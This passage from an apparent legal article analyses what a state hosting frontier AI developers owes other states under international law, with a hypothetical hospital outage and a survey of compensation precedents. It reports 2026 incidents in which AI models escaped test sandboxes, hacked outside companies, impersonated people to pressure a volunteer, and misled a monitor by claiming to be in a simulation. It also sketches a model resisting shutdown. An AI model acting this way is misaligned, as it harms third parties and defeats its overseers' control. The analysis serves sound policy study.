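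According to an explanation elsewhere in the article, a highly capable system might pursue a badly specified goal, resist being switched off because that would prevent it from reaching the goal, and copy itself to other computers. This account gives a government something specific to investigate, which is probably enough to count as a plausible indication of risk, even though it does not establish how likely the outcome is.

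#### Does precaution apply outside environmental law?

The argument is weakest where it extends precaution beyond environmental law. Druzin and colleagues cite treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, a World Trade Organization agreement on health measures, and European Union decisions on public health. These examples show that states can agree to use precaution in other areas, but not that it applies without their agreement.

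The article's footnotes cite opposing authority. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst thought that general international law confined the precautionary principle to the environment. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found no authoritative decision by an international court that recognised precaution as a general principle.

#### Does it require action?

Some lawyers read precaution only as a justification for regulating. On that reading, H could defend restrictions on D's tests against a trade complaint, but it would not have to impose any. In reply, Druzin and colleagues cite the Seabed Disputes Chamber's opinion and *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), in which the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to seriously assess certain industrial risks or inform the public about them.

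This reply is good support for a duty to assess risks and tell people about them. But Druzin and colleagues go further and suggest that governments should keep AI products off the market until they fully understand the possible adverse effects. Nobody fully understands a large AI model, so this would come close to a ban. Druzin and colleagues concede that placing the burden of proof on developers lacks sufficient international support, and the ICJ refused to reverse the burden in Pulp Mills.

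#### Does the right to life cover such uncertain threats?

The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a global treaty on civil and political rights, said in 2019 that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody dies. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), it considered the danger from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. European judges have also applied the right to life to natural disasters. Druzin and colleagues sensibly infer that the threat need not come from a person, so a state could not avoid its duty by blaming a runaway AI system.

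The cases give stronger support to a duty to anticipate harm than to a duty to prevent extinction. The Committee endorsed precaution in a passage about the environment and climate change, and it found no violation of the right to life in the Australian case. In the Istanbul case, everyone knew that methane could explode and only the date was uncertain, whereas experts disagree about whether AI could cause extinction.

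The argument would be stronger if it relied on the right to life alone. If that right already requires states to investigate grave and plausible dangers, nobody has to prove that precaution is a general principle. The dispute over victims abroad also matters less, because human extinction would also kill everyone in H, and they are within H's jurisdiction under any view of jurisdiction. A resident of H would still have to show that the danger affected her enough to make her a victim.

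H would therefore have to assess the danger and have a legal framework for controlling it, including some supervision of private developers. Druzin and colleagues do not say which rules H should adopt, and human rights law leaves governments considerable choice. H could use licences, inspections or mandatory reports, but it would find it hard to defend doing nothing.

### The objection that regulation costs too much

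John McGinnis, an American law professor whom Druzin and colleagues quote, sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI now for existential risk. He argues that the benefits of AI are certain and large, while experts do not agree that the danger exists, so governments should wait until they know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, also quoted in the article, warn that precaution would discourage people from developing and using AI, and so hold back economic growth and social progress.

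Druzin and colleagues reply that international law calls for cost-effective measures rather than a full cost-benefit analysis. A cost-effective measure is the cheapest way to reach a chosen level of safety. A cost-benefit analysis also assesses whether that level is worth the cost. Druzin and colleagues add that Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar whose criticism of precaution McGinnis uses, accepts precaution for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. Sunstein calls this an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle".

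The point about Sunstein is effective, but even with the distinction between the two kinds of analysis, somebody still has to weigh burdens when choosing the level of safety. The International Law Commission's prevention articles weigh the benefits of an activity against its risks, and *Osman* rules out disproportionate burdens. If D's model could help doctors find a treatment a year earlier, stopping all work on it might also lead to deaths, and UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, encourages states to use AI to protect health.

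McGinnis therefore has a serious argument against a long halt to AI development, but a much weaker one against requiring D to test a model for dangerous abilities and report the results. Such a rule would impose little burden compared with the possible harm, and it would produce the knowledge that he wants governments to wait for. Waiting is also a poor policy when a mistake would be irreversible.

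### What H would have to do after the outage

Suppose a patient in V dies because the hospital's systems are down. If human rights law protects that patient against H's failures, H must investigate on its own initiative, without waiting for V to prove what happened inside D's laboratory.

H needs to act faster here than after many factory accidents, because D could overwrite its logs or alter the model within days. On the first day, H should order D to preserve the logs, the escaped version of the model and the relevant staff messages. It should also ask V for the hospital's records, because nobody can show that the outage caused the death without them.

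The investigators should be independent of the people they may have to blame. If H's cyber agency had approved the test, another authority should lead the inquiry, and D's internal review could supply evidence but not replace the inquiry. The investigators would need to question H's officials as well as D's engineers. In particular, they should find out who received D's report and what the recipients did with it.

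Punishment is harder in the original case, where H had no rules on dangerous tests. H cannot pass a criminal law after the outage and apply it to D's staff, because human rights law forbids retroactive punishment. It may be able to prosecute them for an existing offence, such as causing death through negligence. If no offence fits, the families' best complaint is that H never had a law that could deter this conduct.

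Druzin and colleagues argue that developers who go ahead with a gravely risky system should bear greater responsibility, even if they could not predict what it would do. Taken literally, this standard could cover a great many engineers, since nobody can predict everything a large model will do. A prosecutor would do better to prove that particular managers knew the model could break into networks and connected it to the internet anyway.

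A fine and compensation might be enough, without a prison sentence, if a junior engineer followed a procedure that everyone reasonably thought was safe. But if senior managers ignored repeated warnings and somebody died, a $5,000 fine for a company that earns billions would look much like the two-month sentence in Kennedy's case.

The same duties apply even if H enforced good rules. Suppose an engineer secretly connected the cable after the inspectors left. If H investigates properly but never identifies her, it has probably met its duty. If H identifies her and takes no action against her, it is in much the same position as Mexico was in Janes, however careful it was before the test.

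## What care a state hosting frontier AI developers would owe

In July 2026 a real accident closely resembled the invented one at D. OpenAI had switched off some of its models' safeguards to test how well they could attack computer systems at full strength. The models broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 21 July and called it unprecedented.

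This accident took no hospital offline, but after it and the others that developers admitted to over the next two months, a government can no longer claim not to know that such accidents happen. These cases also make it possible to examine, one measure at a time, what a host state would have to do if the duty of prevention covers AI.

### What host states can now be said to know

OpenAI's disclosure led its competitor Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its models entered the systems of outside organisations. In one, a model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. A later search found a fourth case, from January 2026. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had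 left the connection open.

Irregular, an outside testing firm, had built those tests, and the same fault affected three more developers. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a real website with the same name as the fictional target. Meta admitted the next day that its model had hacked another company during testing (Claims Journal, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026). Google was the last to disclose, confirming on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). Google said that the model did no damage and stopped once it had worked out that the companies were real (Xinhua, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026).

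These accounts come mostly from the developers, who chose what to disclose, and they do not always agree with other accounts. The law firm HSF Kramer writes that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, but OpenAI says in its statement that its own security team discovered the activity. A government inquiry could and should settle this, because a developer cannot warn anyone if it cannot detect that its model has left its systems.

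The UK government has its own evidence from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests frontier models. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July. In 10 runs, according to its *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. One model created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

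AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the exercise is a much better guide to D's situation than to what ordinary customers can do, because developers also switch off such filters in their own tests. According to OpenAI, an earlier AISI evaluation had shown that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face break-in, can increasingly sustain complex, multi-step attacks over long periods.

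Governments had some warning even before July. In a June 2026 joint statement that Kurosaki quotes, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said that frontier models were transforming offensive cyber capabilities, on a timeline of "months, not years". The statement covered what the models could do, not the chance that developers would lose control of them. Until 21 July, but not afterwards, a host state could still say that the developers themselves did not know they had lost control of models.

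Suppose D's accident happened in December 2026. H's defence that it never read D's report would be weak, since any government with a frontier developer on its territory had by then read about the same accident at four companies. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* also describes three further events in October 2026, in which agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff during another firm's evaluation.

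### Was any other state injured?

The Hugging Face case does not help a foreign claimant much. HSF Kramer places Hugging Face in the United States, and Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, treats both Hugging Face and OpenAI as American. A state cannot owe itself reparation, but because Hugging Face has users worldwide, another state could complain if the models had taken its nationals' data. Nobody has shown that the models took such data.

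The clearest foreign victim is DseWiki, a German-language website for programmers. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had used it as a message board, making more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI said this was unrelated to Hugging Face. Benton (2026) counts more than 18,000 posts and says the agents had permission only to read the site. Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had since found traces of what seemed to be OpenAI's agents on more websites.

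Germany would have a weak claim against the United States over DseWiki. Having to clear thousands of junk posts off a hobbyists' site is a nuisance, but probably not significant harm. Germany's own 2021 position paper treats negligible effects as below the threshold for a violation of sovereignty, although France and the African Union take the view that unauthorised access like this would be a violation if the American government had carried it out. The researchers found the edits only in late August, so it would be hard to show that American officials knew of them in time to stop them. The members of the European Parliament whom Benton quotes wanted the EU's AI Office to use its new powers, which is a demand for regulation, not a claim against another state.

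For most of the other incidents, the developers have not said which countries the victims were in, so the victims may all have been American or a dozen states may have been affected. Anthropic's first report says that the two organisations it had reached had noticed nothing. An injured state might therefore never learn that it has a claim.

Deliberate misuse has done more obvious damage abroad. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes a month-long operation that began in December 2025, in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude against several Mexican government agencies and took large amounts of data. Mexico was clearly injured, but its case against the United States would be harder than V's, because someone else chose to attack and Mexico would have to show what the United States should have required Anthropic to do about its customers.

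Britain's position differs from that of every other state here because AISI is part of the British government. Running the July tests was therefore British state conduct, and a state whose systems they damaged would not need to argue that Britain had failed to regulate anyone. Britain could object that nobody had told the models to deceive people, but under the Articles on State Responsibility a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. That rule was written for human officials, so an injured state would do better to argue that the model was the officials' equipment, like a government drone, and that Britain is responsible for where its equipment goes.

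### A law that reaches developers

A host state needs some legal means to supervise an AI developer. Under the 2001 prevention articles and the Pulp Mills judgment, a state should have suitable rules for private operators. By December 2026, a few governments had written such rules for AI.

| Government | Main law | Position in December 2026 | Would it have covered D's test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689 | Duties on the largest models since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Doubtful if D had not released the model |
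| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since January 2026 | Yes, if D was large enough |
| New York | RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in 2027 | Not yet |
| United States (federal) | No general statute on frontier AI | A policy framework looks to future legislation | Only through general laws, such as those on hacking |
| China | Interim Measures on generative AI services | In force since August 2023 | Probably not, if D offered the public nothing |

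Most of these laws deal with products, which leaves the gap shown in the last column. The EU's Act generally excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and China's Interim Measures exclude developers that do not offer their service to the public in China. The accidents of 2026 happened during tests, some of which involved models that the public could not use. California's statute comes closest to addressing the problem because it requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of a model.

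The laws also differ on which models and developers they cover. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 basic calculations. California's threshold is 10^26, ten times higher, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. The EU defines systemic risk by effects on the EU market, so a developer could comply fully with the EU law without giving much thought to V.

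American federal policy may narrow the existing coverage. Oweke explains in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* that the White House wants federal legislation to replace varying state AI laws, although he thinks Congress is too divided to pass it soon. The United States can count California's statute towards its own diligence, just as it must answer for California's omissions. If Congress overrode that statute without replacing it, the American defence would be weaker than if California had never acted, because the country would have removed a safeguard it knew to be workable.

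### Assessing the risk before training, testing and release

The duty to assess comes from Article 7 of the prevention articles and from the International Court of Justice's decision on Costa Rica's road. Both require the assessment before the activity starts, but with AI it is not obvious when that is. A model's abilities emerge during training, so an assessment made beforehand is partly guesswork, and one made only before release would have come too late in 2026. H would need at least three assessments: a rough one before a large training run, a second before anybody tests the model with its safeguards off, and a third before release.

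Only the second would have helped V. HSF Kramer advises developers to treat the evaluation itself as a risk, and to settle in advance who may authorise weaker safeguards and how to check containment. An assessor at D would have had three simple questions to answer: whether the test machine really had no route to the internet, whether the model could solve the task without leaving the test network, and whether somebody with the power to stop the test was watching it run. In 2026 the answer to each was no at least once. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved.

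Several laws now require AI developers to assess or disclose risks. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the largest models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to carry out and document adversarial tests. In California, a large developer must publish its approach to catastrophic risk and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use of its models. China requires a security assessment before the launch of public services that can influence opinion or mobilise people, but this is aimed more at what a model says than at its ability to break into computer systems. The US federal government has no general rule.

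### Independent testing

International law gives only indirect support for outside testers. The International Law Commission expected the state to choose an authority to evaluate an operator's assessment, but did not say whether that authority must examine the plant (or, for AI, the model) for itself.

Anthropic's conduct is the best argument against a state relying only on a developer's account of its own incidents. In July the company thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the set-up was more at fault than the model's behaviour. By September it had changed its mind, finding that its models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real and had pursued the task recklessly. It also regretted relying so heavily on what the models said they believed, and its first search had missed the fourth incident. The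 correction was unusually candid, and Anthropic has since given METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to its records and staff. But a government that had accepted the July report would have been wrong for two months about how dangerous the models were.

Outside testers can cause accidents as well as find them. Irregular and AISI were both outside testers. If H requires independent tests, it should hold testers to the same containment rules as developers, so that the danger doesn't simply move from developers to testers.

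The European Commission can evaluate a large model itself or appoint experts to do so. A voluntary code under the EU's AI Act asks developers to use independent evaluators in many cases. California requires large developers to disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. Federal testers in the United States have worked with developers under voluntary agreements since 2024. These agreements give the government useful knowledge, but no right to information that a developer prefers to withhold.

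### Licences and the power to halt a test

Read literally, Article 6 of the prevention articles would require H to license D's riskier tests. None of the laws in the table requires a licence to train or test a frontier model.

An emergency power is easier to justify than a licence, because the Alabama award suggests that H could not excuse its inaction by saying that it had no such power. Even without a licensing office, H could have an official who can order D to disconnect a machine at any hour.

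The events of 2026 suggest that such an order would be practical. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day its reviewers found possible internet access. AISI ended its runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alarm. OpenAI deactivated the prototype that had helped break into Hugging Face. All three cooperated willingly, but H needs the power to issue such an order in case a developer does not.

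The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but this power applies to models on the European market and might not cover unreleased ones. Chinese authorities can order a provider to suspend a public service. California's statute relies on civil penalties of up to a million dollars per violation, which may deter a developer but do not themselves shut down a model.

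### Keeping model weights secure

Model weights need protection because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. No international decision mentions weights, so V would have to argue from the general duty to take appropriate measures, perhaps by comparing D's servers to a poorly locked store of dangerous chemicals.

The Biden administration created the first export control on advanced model weights on national security grounds, and the government rescinded the rule in May 2025. Kurosaki uses this history to show that the United States regards weights as a security asset. V could use it to show that American officials had long known that stolen weights could be dangerous. But it does not show that they believed they owed protection to anyone else, because the rule's stated purpose was American security. If anything, the repeal suggests the opposite.

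The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the largest models and the hardware they run on. California requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights. The US federal government and China had mainly general security laws to cover these risks.

Requiring developers to secure weights against theft is also easier to justify than banning their publication. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, the leading commercial models refused to handle the malicious code because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Sherman recounts that the company used an openly available Chinese model instead. The prevention articles require weighing an activity's benefits, so a tribunal would have to count this defensive use as a benefit of publishing weights.

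### Reporting incidents and warning other states

International law is clearest on the duty to warn. In the Corfu Channel case, Albania had to warn ships about the mines in its waters. Article 17 of the prevention articles goes further and requires a state to notify other states of an emergency without delay, by the quickest means it has, and to give them the relevant information. Article 16 expects the state to have already prepared a plan for such emergencies. A host state can notify others of an AI emergency only if the developer tells it first.

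Disclosure in 2026 was slow. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Irregular told the four developers in late July and how they went public separately. The public learned in September of break-ins that Google's model had carried out in May. In August, Irregular declined to say whether other clients had had the same problem when asked by Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. The developers or their testers did inform the affected companies, but it is much less clear whether any foreign government was told.

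The reporting laws might not have required D to report this incident promptly, or at all. Under the EU's Act, developers of the largest models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and HSF Kramer notes that the Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. But the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. V's hospitals were running again after four days, so D could argue that the disruption was reversible and that it had nothing to report unless a patient was harmed. California's definition likewise covers a loss of control that causes death or injury. Its normal deadline is 15 days, and V's outage would have been over for a week and a half by then, though a developer must report within 24 hours if people are in imminent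 danger. New York's law will allow 72 hours.

Google's three break-ins would probably not count under either the European or the Californian definition, because they hurt nobody. That is a weakness in both definitions, since near misses are the warnings a careful government most needs. Air safety regulators have collected them for decades.

The AI laws contain almost no provisions on warning other governments. The closest equivalent is in NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, which requires companies within its scope to send an early warning within 24 hours and national authorities to inform other affected member states. This does not help V if it is outside the EU.

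### Checks on customers by computing providers

D's developers are few and easy to find, but their customers may number in the millions, as may those of the companies that rent out computing power. *From Compute to Coercion*, an academic proposal, would have these compute providers do part of the state's work by identifying customers, keeping records, reporting defined kinds of high-risk activity and suspending access in serious cases. Their duties would be heavier where the danger is graver or the provider has more control. The paper argues only that a state that already owes due diligence under international law could use the providers to carry it out, not that companies owe it themselves.

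The proposal would have helped Mexico more than V. A check on customers might reveal someone renting a lot of computing power under a false name, but it would have found nothing wrong with D, a well-known company testing its own model. The proposal might still help if D rented its machines, since the provider could notice strange traffic leaving them. AISI discovered its own incident this way, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers.

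Governments have hardly begun to make cloud companies check their customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report some large training runs. The EU's AI Act contains no such duty. China requires people to register under their real names for certain network services, but not to find dangerous AI work. Strict checks would also give governments a lot of information about who is computing what, and customers' human rights limit how strict the host state's checks could be.

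### Enforcement

Under Pulp Mills, a state does not meet its duty of diligence by adopting a rule it never enforces. By December 2026, few AI rules had been in force long enough to show much about how well states would enforce them. The European Commission had held its enforcement powers over the largest models for four months. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of 20 billion dollars, 3 per cent is 600 million dollars. California's maximum fine of a million dollars per violation would be 0.005 per cent of the same company's sales, so the risk of bad publicity probably deters it more than the fine.

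Most of the laws depend heavily on what developers write about themselves. The members of the European Parliament who reacted to DseWiki objected to this reliance. H would be in a stronger position if its inspectors sometimes arrived unannounced and tried to reach the internet from a test machine that was supposed to have no access. This check takes an afternoon and tests for the fault behind most of the break-ins at outside companies.

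### What national laws can prove

V could cite other governments' laws as evidence that a measure is feasible. H would struggle to call incident reporting impossible when California requires it, and D may already be sending reports to Brussels because it sells its models in Europe. V could also cite these laws as evidence of what a careful government thinks necessary, since the International Court of Justice expects states to pay attention to current standards even when they are not binding.

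The developers' own reforms can serve the same purpose. OpenAI tightened its infrastructure controls after July and accepted that this would slow its research. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made in the month after its first disclosure, and the company has set requirements for outside partners that want to run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. If D's competitors had all adopted such requirements by September, H would need a reason for not asking D about them in December.

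This evidence gives V limited support. A handful of governments do not establish a general practice, and Oweke's survey shows how widely the others differ: Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks, India has chosen non-binding guidelines and Brazil's bill has not passed. The laws are very new and differ on which models they cover. None contains a settled technical standard for isolating a test, like the one the Pulp Mills judges could take from the European document on paper mills. Lawmakers also did not say that international law required them to legislate, so these laws are better evidence of how much care is reasonable than of whether H owed V any care.

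### Three objections

A duty to take "appropriate measures" can guide H even though it is vague at the margins. No lawyer can deduce from it whether H must inspect D monthly or yearly, or whether the threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26 calculations, but V's complaint does not depend on such details. A government that reads of one company after another leaving a test connected to the internet can see without a treaty that it should ask its own developers about their connections. H might complain about the vagueness, but it also lets H decide how to comply, since a tribunal should accept any reasonable set of measures and not just the one V would have chosen.

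The objection about rivals has more force. If H slows its developers and another state does not, H may lose the lead and the danger may remain. HSF Kramer similarly thinks that limits on what models can do will work only if the whole industry agrees to them internationally, and it sees no sign of such agreement. This is a good reason to doubt that H must unilaterally halt the training of stronger models, but a poor reason to leave a test machine online. The less burdensome measures would delay developers by weeks at most. H's rivals owe the same duty to V, and their carelessness does not excuse H's, although H may fairly point out that nobody is likely to take the largest AI powers to court over theirs.

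Anthropic's findings support a third objection, that nobody knows which measures work. Its pre-release checks did not reveal behaviour this serious. One of its new monitoring systems would have missed the worst incident because it accepted the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic recreated that incident, the same model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of attempts, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 per cent.

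H therefore could not satisfy its duty by relying on a developer's assurance that a model is well behaved. The uncertainty is mostly about the models, though, rather than how their test environments are set up. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and it found that monitors that block actions in real time catch this behaviour reliably. Isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI's models broke out of an environment that was meant to be sealed, but a second barrier and a person watching would have made that harder. H can owe V such precautions without knowing that they will work.

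### Which duties are well supported

The duty to warn other states has the firmest legal basis. It follows from Corfu Channel, so H would owe it even if no general duty of prevention covered AI, provided that the accidental escape counts as a use of H's territory against V's rights. The duty to have the power to order a shutdown is almost as well founded, because H could not comply with that rule without this power.

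If the duty of prevention applies to AI, three more measures are well supported: a law covering the few developers whose models are known to be dangerous, an assessment before they test such a model without safeguards, and real enforcement of both. Each measure rests on decisions about other industries that the International Court of Justice has applied more than once. The accidents of 2026 also make it hard to call the risk speculative.

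Incident reporting, security for weights and independent testing are arguable requirements. To do its job, H needs information from D and some way to check it, but international law does not require that the information come in a fixed form within 72 hours, or that an outsider run the tests. The case for reporting is the strongest of the three, since a warning from H is worth little if V has already heard of the escape. Requiring a licence for each dangerous test is also arguable. It has a clear basis in the 2001 articles, but no government in the table had adopted such a requirement.

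Customer checks by computing providers, a ban on publishing model weights, and a halt to training are still only proposals in international law. A state may adopt any of them as policy, but a victim state could not yet show that the host state broke the law by declining to.

Measured against this list, the United States would have had trouble defending itself in December 2026 if one of its developers had shut down V's hospitals. It could have pointed to California's statute, its voluntary testing agreements and its criminal law on hacking, but it would have had to explain why, more than four months after the Hugging Face disclosure, no general federal law required developers to show that dangerous tests were contained. China could face a similar difficulty over a test that never reached the public, because its rules for generative AI apply to services offered to the public and not to laboratory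 work.

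## Causation, compensation and who can bring a claim

Even if a tribunal rules that H broke its duty to V, V must show how much of the loss resulted from H's failure before V can be awarded 200 million dollars. V also has to find a tribunal with the power to hear the case, which may be the hardest part if H is a great power.

### Breach without damage

In *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), the International Court of Justice required proof of damage and causation only for reparation, the remedy a responsible state owes for an injury. Reparation can be restitution (restoring what was there before), compensation, or satisfaction, such as an apology or a court's formal finding of breach.

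A state can breach a duty to assess a risk or pass a law even if no harm follows. The climate opinion gives failing to regulate emissions and failing to assess environmental impact as examples of wrongful acts. Article 14(3) of the Articles on State Responsibility seems to conflict with the rule that a breach needs no damage, but it covers only duties to prevent an event, which a state breaches only when the event occurs. The International Court of Justice (2007) applied Article 14(3) in Bosnia's case against Serbia.

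Suppose D's model escapes, spends an hour inside V's networks and breaks nothing. If H's only duty was to prevent significant harm, V has no claim. If H also had to assess the test beforehand and did not, V could obtain a ruling that H broke the law, but no compensation, because V lost nothing.

### Would proper regulation have stopped the harm?

To win compensation, V must prove "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between H's wrongful act and the injury. This means the causal link must not be too remote, and the evidence for it must be strong enough.

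Causation is fairly easy to establish for an act. If a state's workers cut down a neighbour's trees, the cause of the loss is clear. With an omission, the court has to imagine what would have happened if the state had done its duty.

In the Bosnia case, the International Court of Justice asked whether the Srebrenica genocide would have been averted if Serbia had met its obligations. Serbia had considerable influence over the Bosnian Serbs, but nobody had shown that this influence would have been enough. The lack of proof did not excuse Serbia's inaction, but it led the Court to refuse compensation and treat its declaration of Serbia's breach as sufficient satisfaction.

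The Court could have awarded compensation for Serbia's indifference itself, as the commissioners did for Mexico's in the Janes case. But it had little reason to explore this because, as the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Reparations Database* notes, Bosnia had not explicitly asked for money.

Applied strictly, the Bosnia test favours the state that did least. If H never had any inspectors, nobody knows what they would have found at D, whereas a failed inspection would at least provide evidence of what inspectors can achieve.

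V could more easily argue that H should have ordered D to unplug the machine than that H should have had a licensing law. A licensing law would have helped only if parliament had passed it in time, an agency had hired an inspector, the inspector had visited D before the test, she had noticed the internet connection, and D had obeyed her. If each step had an independent 80 per cent chance, the chance of all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. H also has much more power over D than Serbia had over the Bosnian Serbs, so V has a better chance of proving that an order to unplug the machine would have worked.

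### What courts have awarded

The main cases ended very differently. The sums are in the money of the time.

| Case | What the state did or failed to do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama (1872) | Britain failed to stop Confederate warships | $15.5 million in gold |
| Janes (1926) | Mexico failed to pursue a killer | $12,000 |
| Trail Smelter (1938) | Canada had accepted responsibility for a private smelter's fumes | $78,000, besides $350,000 already agreed |
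| Corfu Channel (1949) | Albania failed to warn ships about mines | £843,947 |
| Bosnia v. Serbia (2007) | Serbia failed to try to prevent genocide | No compensation |
| Costa Rica v. Nicaragua (2018) | Nicaragua dug channels on Costa Rican land | $378,890.59 |
| Congo v. Uganda (2022) | Uganda's army did damage, and Uganda failed to control others in Ituri | $325 million |

Causation was simple in the Alabama case because a ship detained in Liverpool could not have burned American merchant ships. The arbitrators still compensated only some of the consequences. Before giving their award, they rejected the United States' indirect claims for higher insurance costs, the transfer of American shipping to the British flag and the prolongation of the war. They also refused compensation for the American navy's pursuit of the cruisers because they could not separate its cost from the general cost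 of the war.

Corfu Channel is the best precedent for V on the amount of compensation. Albania had only failed to warn of mines that somebody else had laid, yet the Court ordered it to pay for the lost destroyer, the damage to the other one, and the dead and injured sailors. The Court later cited the case as an example of one actor owing full reparation for an injury with several causes. H therefore can't avoid paying simply by blaming D. But Albania took no part in the compensation hearings, and the dispute over payment lasted until a settlement in the 1990s.

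#### Costa Rica v. Nicaragua

Costa Rica's claim against Nicaragua shows how closely a court may examine the expenses a state claims. Besides dredging the San Juan River, Nicaragua had dug channels through a protected Costa Rican wetland, removing nearly 300 trees and clearing about six hectares of vegetation. Nicaragua was therefore responsible for its own act rather than for failing to control someone else.

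In *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2018), the International Court of Justice awarded Costa Rica $120,000 for the lost benefits of the wetland, $2,708.39 for restoring it, $236,032.16 for expenses and $20,150.04 in interest. Business Recorder's *UN court orders Nicaragua to pay $379,000 to Costa Rica* (2018) put Costa Rica's demand at $6.7 million, so it received less than 6 per cent of what it sought. Nicaragua paid in full on 8 March 2018, according to ESCR-Net, a human rights network.

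This was the Court's first award for environmental damage. The Court made an overall estimate instead of adopting either side's method of valuing the wetland. It relied partly on a passage from the Trail Smelter award, under which damages may not rest on guesswork but a reasonable inference is enough, even if the result is only approximate.

The Court was stricter about expenses. It allowed the cost of a dyke that Costa Rica had built to protect the wetland. This included some spare materials, because the site was hard to reach and caution was reasonable. It refused compensation for a helicopter trip that had not gone near the site. It also rejected the claim for the regular salaries of Costa Rican officials, because the government would have had to pay them anyway.

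V should therefore keep invoices from the start of the outage. It could probably recover the cost of the outside engineers who restored the hospital systems, but not the ordinary wages of the civil servants who supervised them.

#### Congo v. Uganda

The Congo's claim was closer to V's, because part of it concerned Uganda's failure to control private armed groups. In *Armed Activities* (2022), the International Court of Justice kept the general rule that the claimant must prove causation, but reversed it for Ituri, the district Uganda had occupied. Uganda owed reparation for each injury there, even one inflicted by another group, unless it proved that its failures as an occupying power had not caused that injury.

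Uganda objected that the conflict between two local communities, the Hema and the Lendu, had begun more than a century before its occupation. It also cited the Bosnia judgment and argued that the violence would have happened anyway. The International Court of Justice rejected the comparison because the Bosnia case did not involve an occupation.

V would like the same reversal of the burden of proof. It could argue that H controls its own territory at least as firmly as Uganda controlled Ituri, and that D's logs are in H. H would cite the Corfu Channel judgment, in which the Court held that control of territory does not by itself shift the burden. V has a good answer, since that passage concerned proof of Albania's responsibility, while the Court shifted the burden for Ituri only after finding Uganda in breach. But the Court tied the reversal so closely to occupation that V probably could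 not count on it. V's safer argument is that courts may apply the burden flexibly when the other side is better placed to establish the facts.

Even with this advantage, the Congo received only 325 million dollars of the roughly 11.35 billion it claimed in compensation, just under 3 per cent. The award consisted of 225 million for harm to people, 40 million for property and 60 million for natural resources, payable in five annual instalments. Much of the evidence no longer existed, so the Court set overall sums within the range that the remaining evidence supported.

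More than half of the claim, about 5.7 billion dollars, was for damage to the Congolese economy as a whole. The Congo had taken an economic model's estimate of the war's total cost and assigned 45 per cent of it to Uganda. The Court rejected this part of the claim entirely, because an unbroken chain of events was not enough to justify compensation and the model was too unreliable for a legal award. If V claimed that the outage had reduced its economic growth by half a per cent, it would probably fail for the same reasons. It would do better to claim for cancelled operations and damaged equipment.

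### Dividing the 200 million dollars

Suppose the model escaped through a flaw that even good rules would not have revealed. H's breach was that no official had the power to order a shutdown. With such a power, H might have ended the outage after one day instead of four. Suppose also that some of V's hospitals had ignored a free software patch for two months, and that the patch would have protected them. V's losses, in millions of dollars, were:

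| | Day 1 | Days 2 to 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals without the patch | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Other hospitals | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Good rules would not have prevented the first day's loss of 60 million dollars, so the dispute is about the other 140 million. Suppose the experts agree that a shutdown order would have had a 60 per cent chance of working by the end of the first day.

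| Approach to causation | Award | Award without losses at unpatched hospitals |
|---|---|---|
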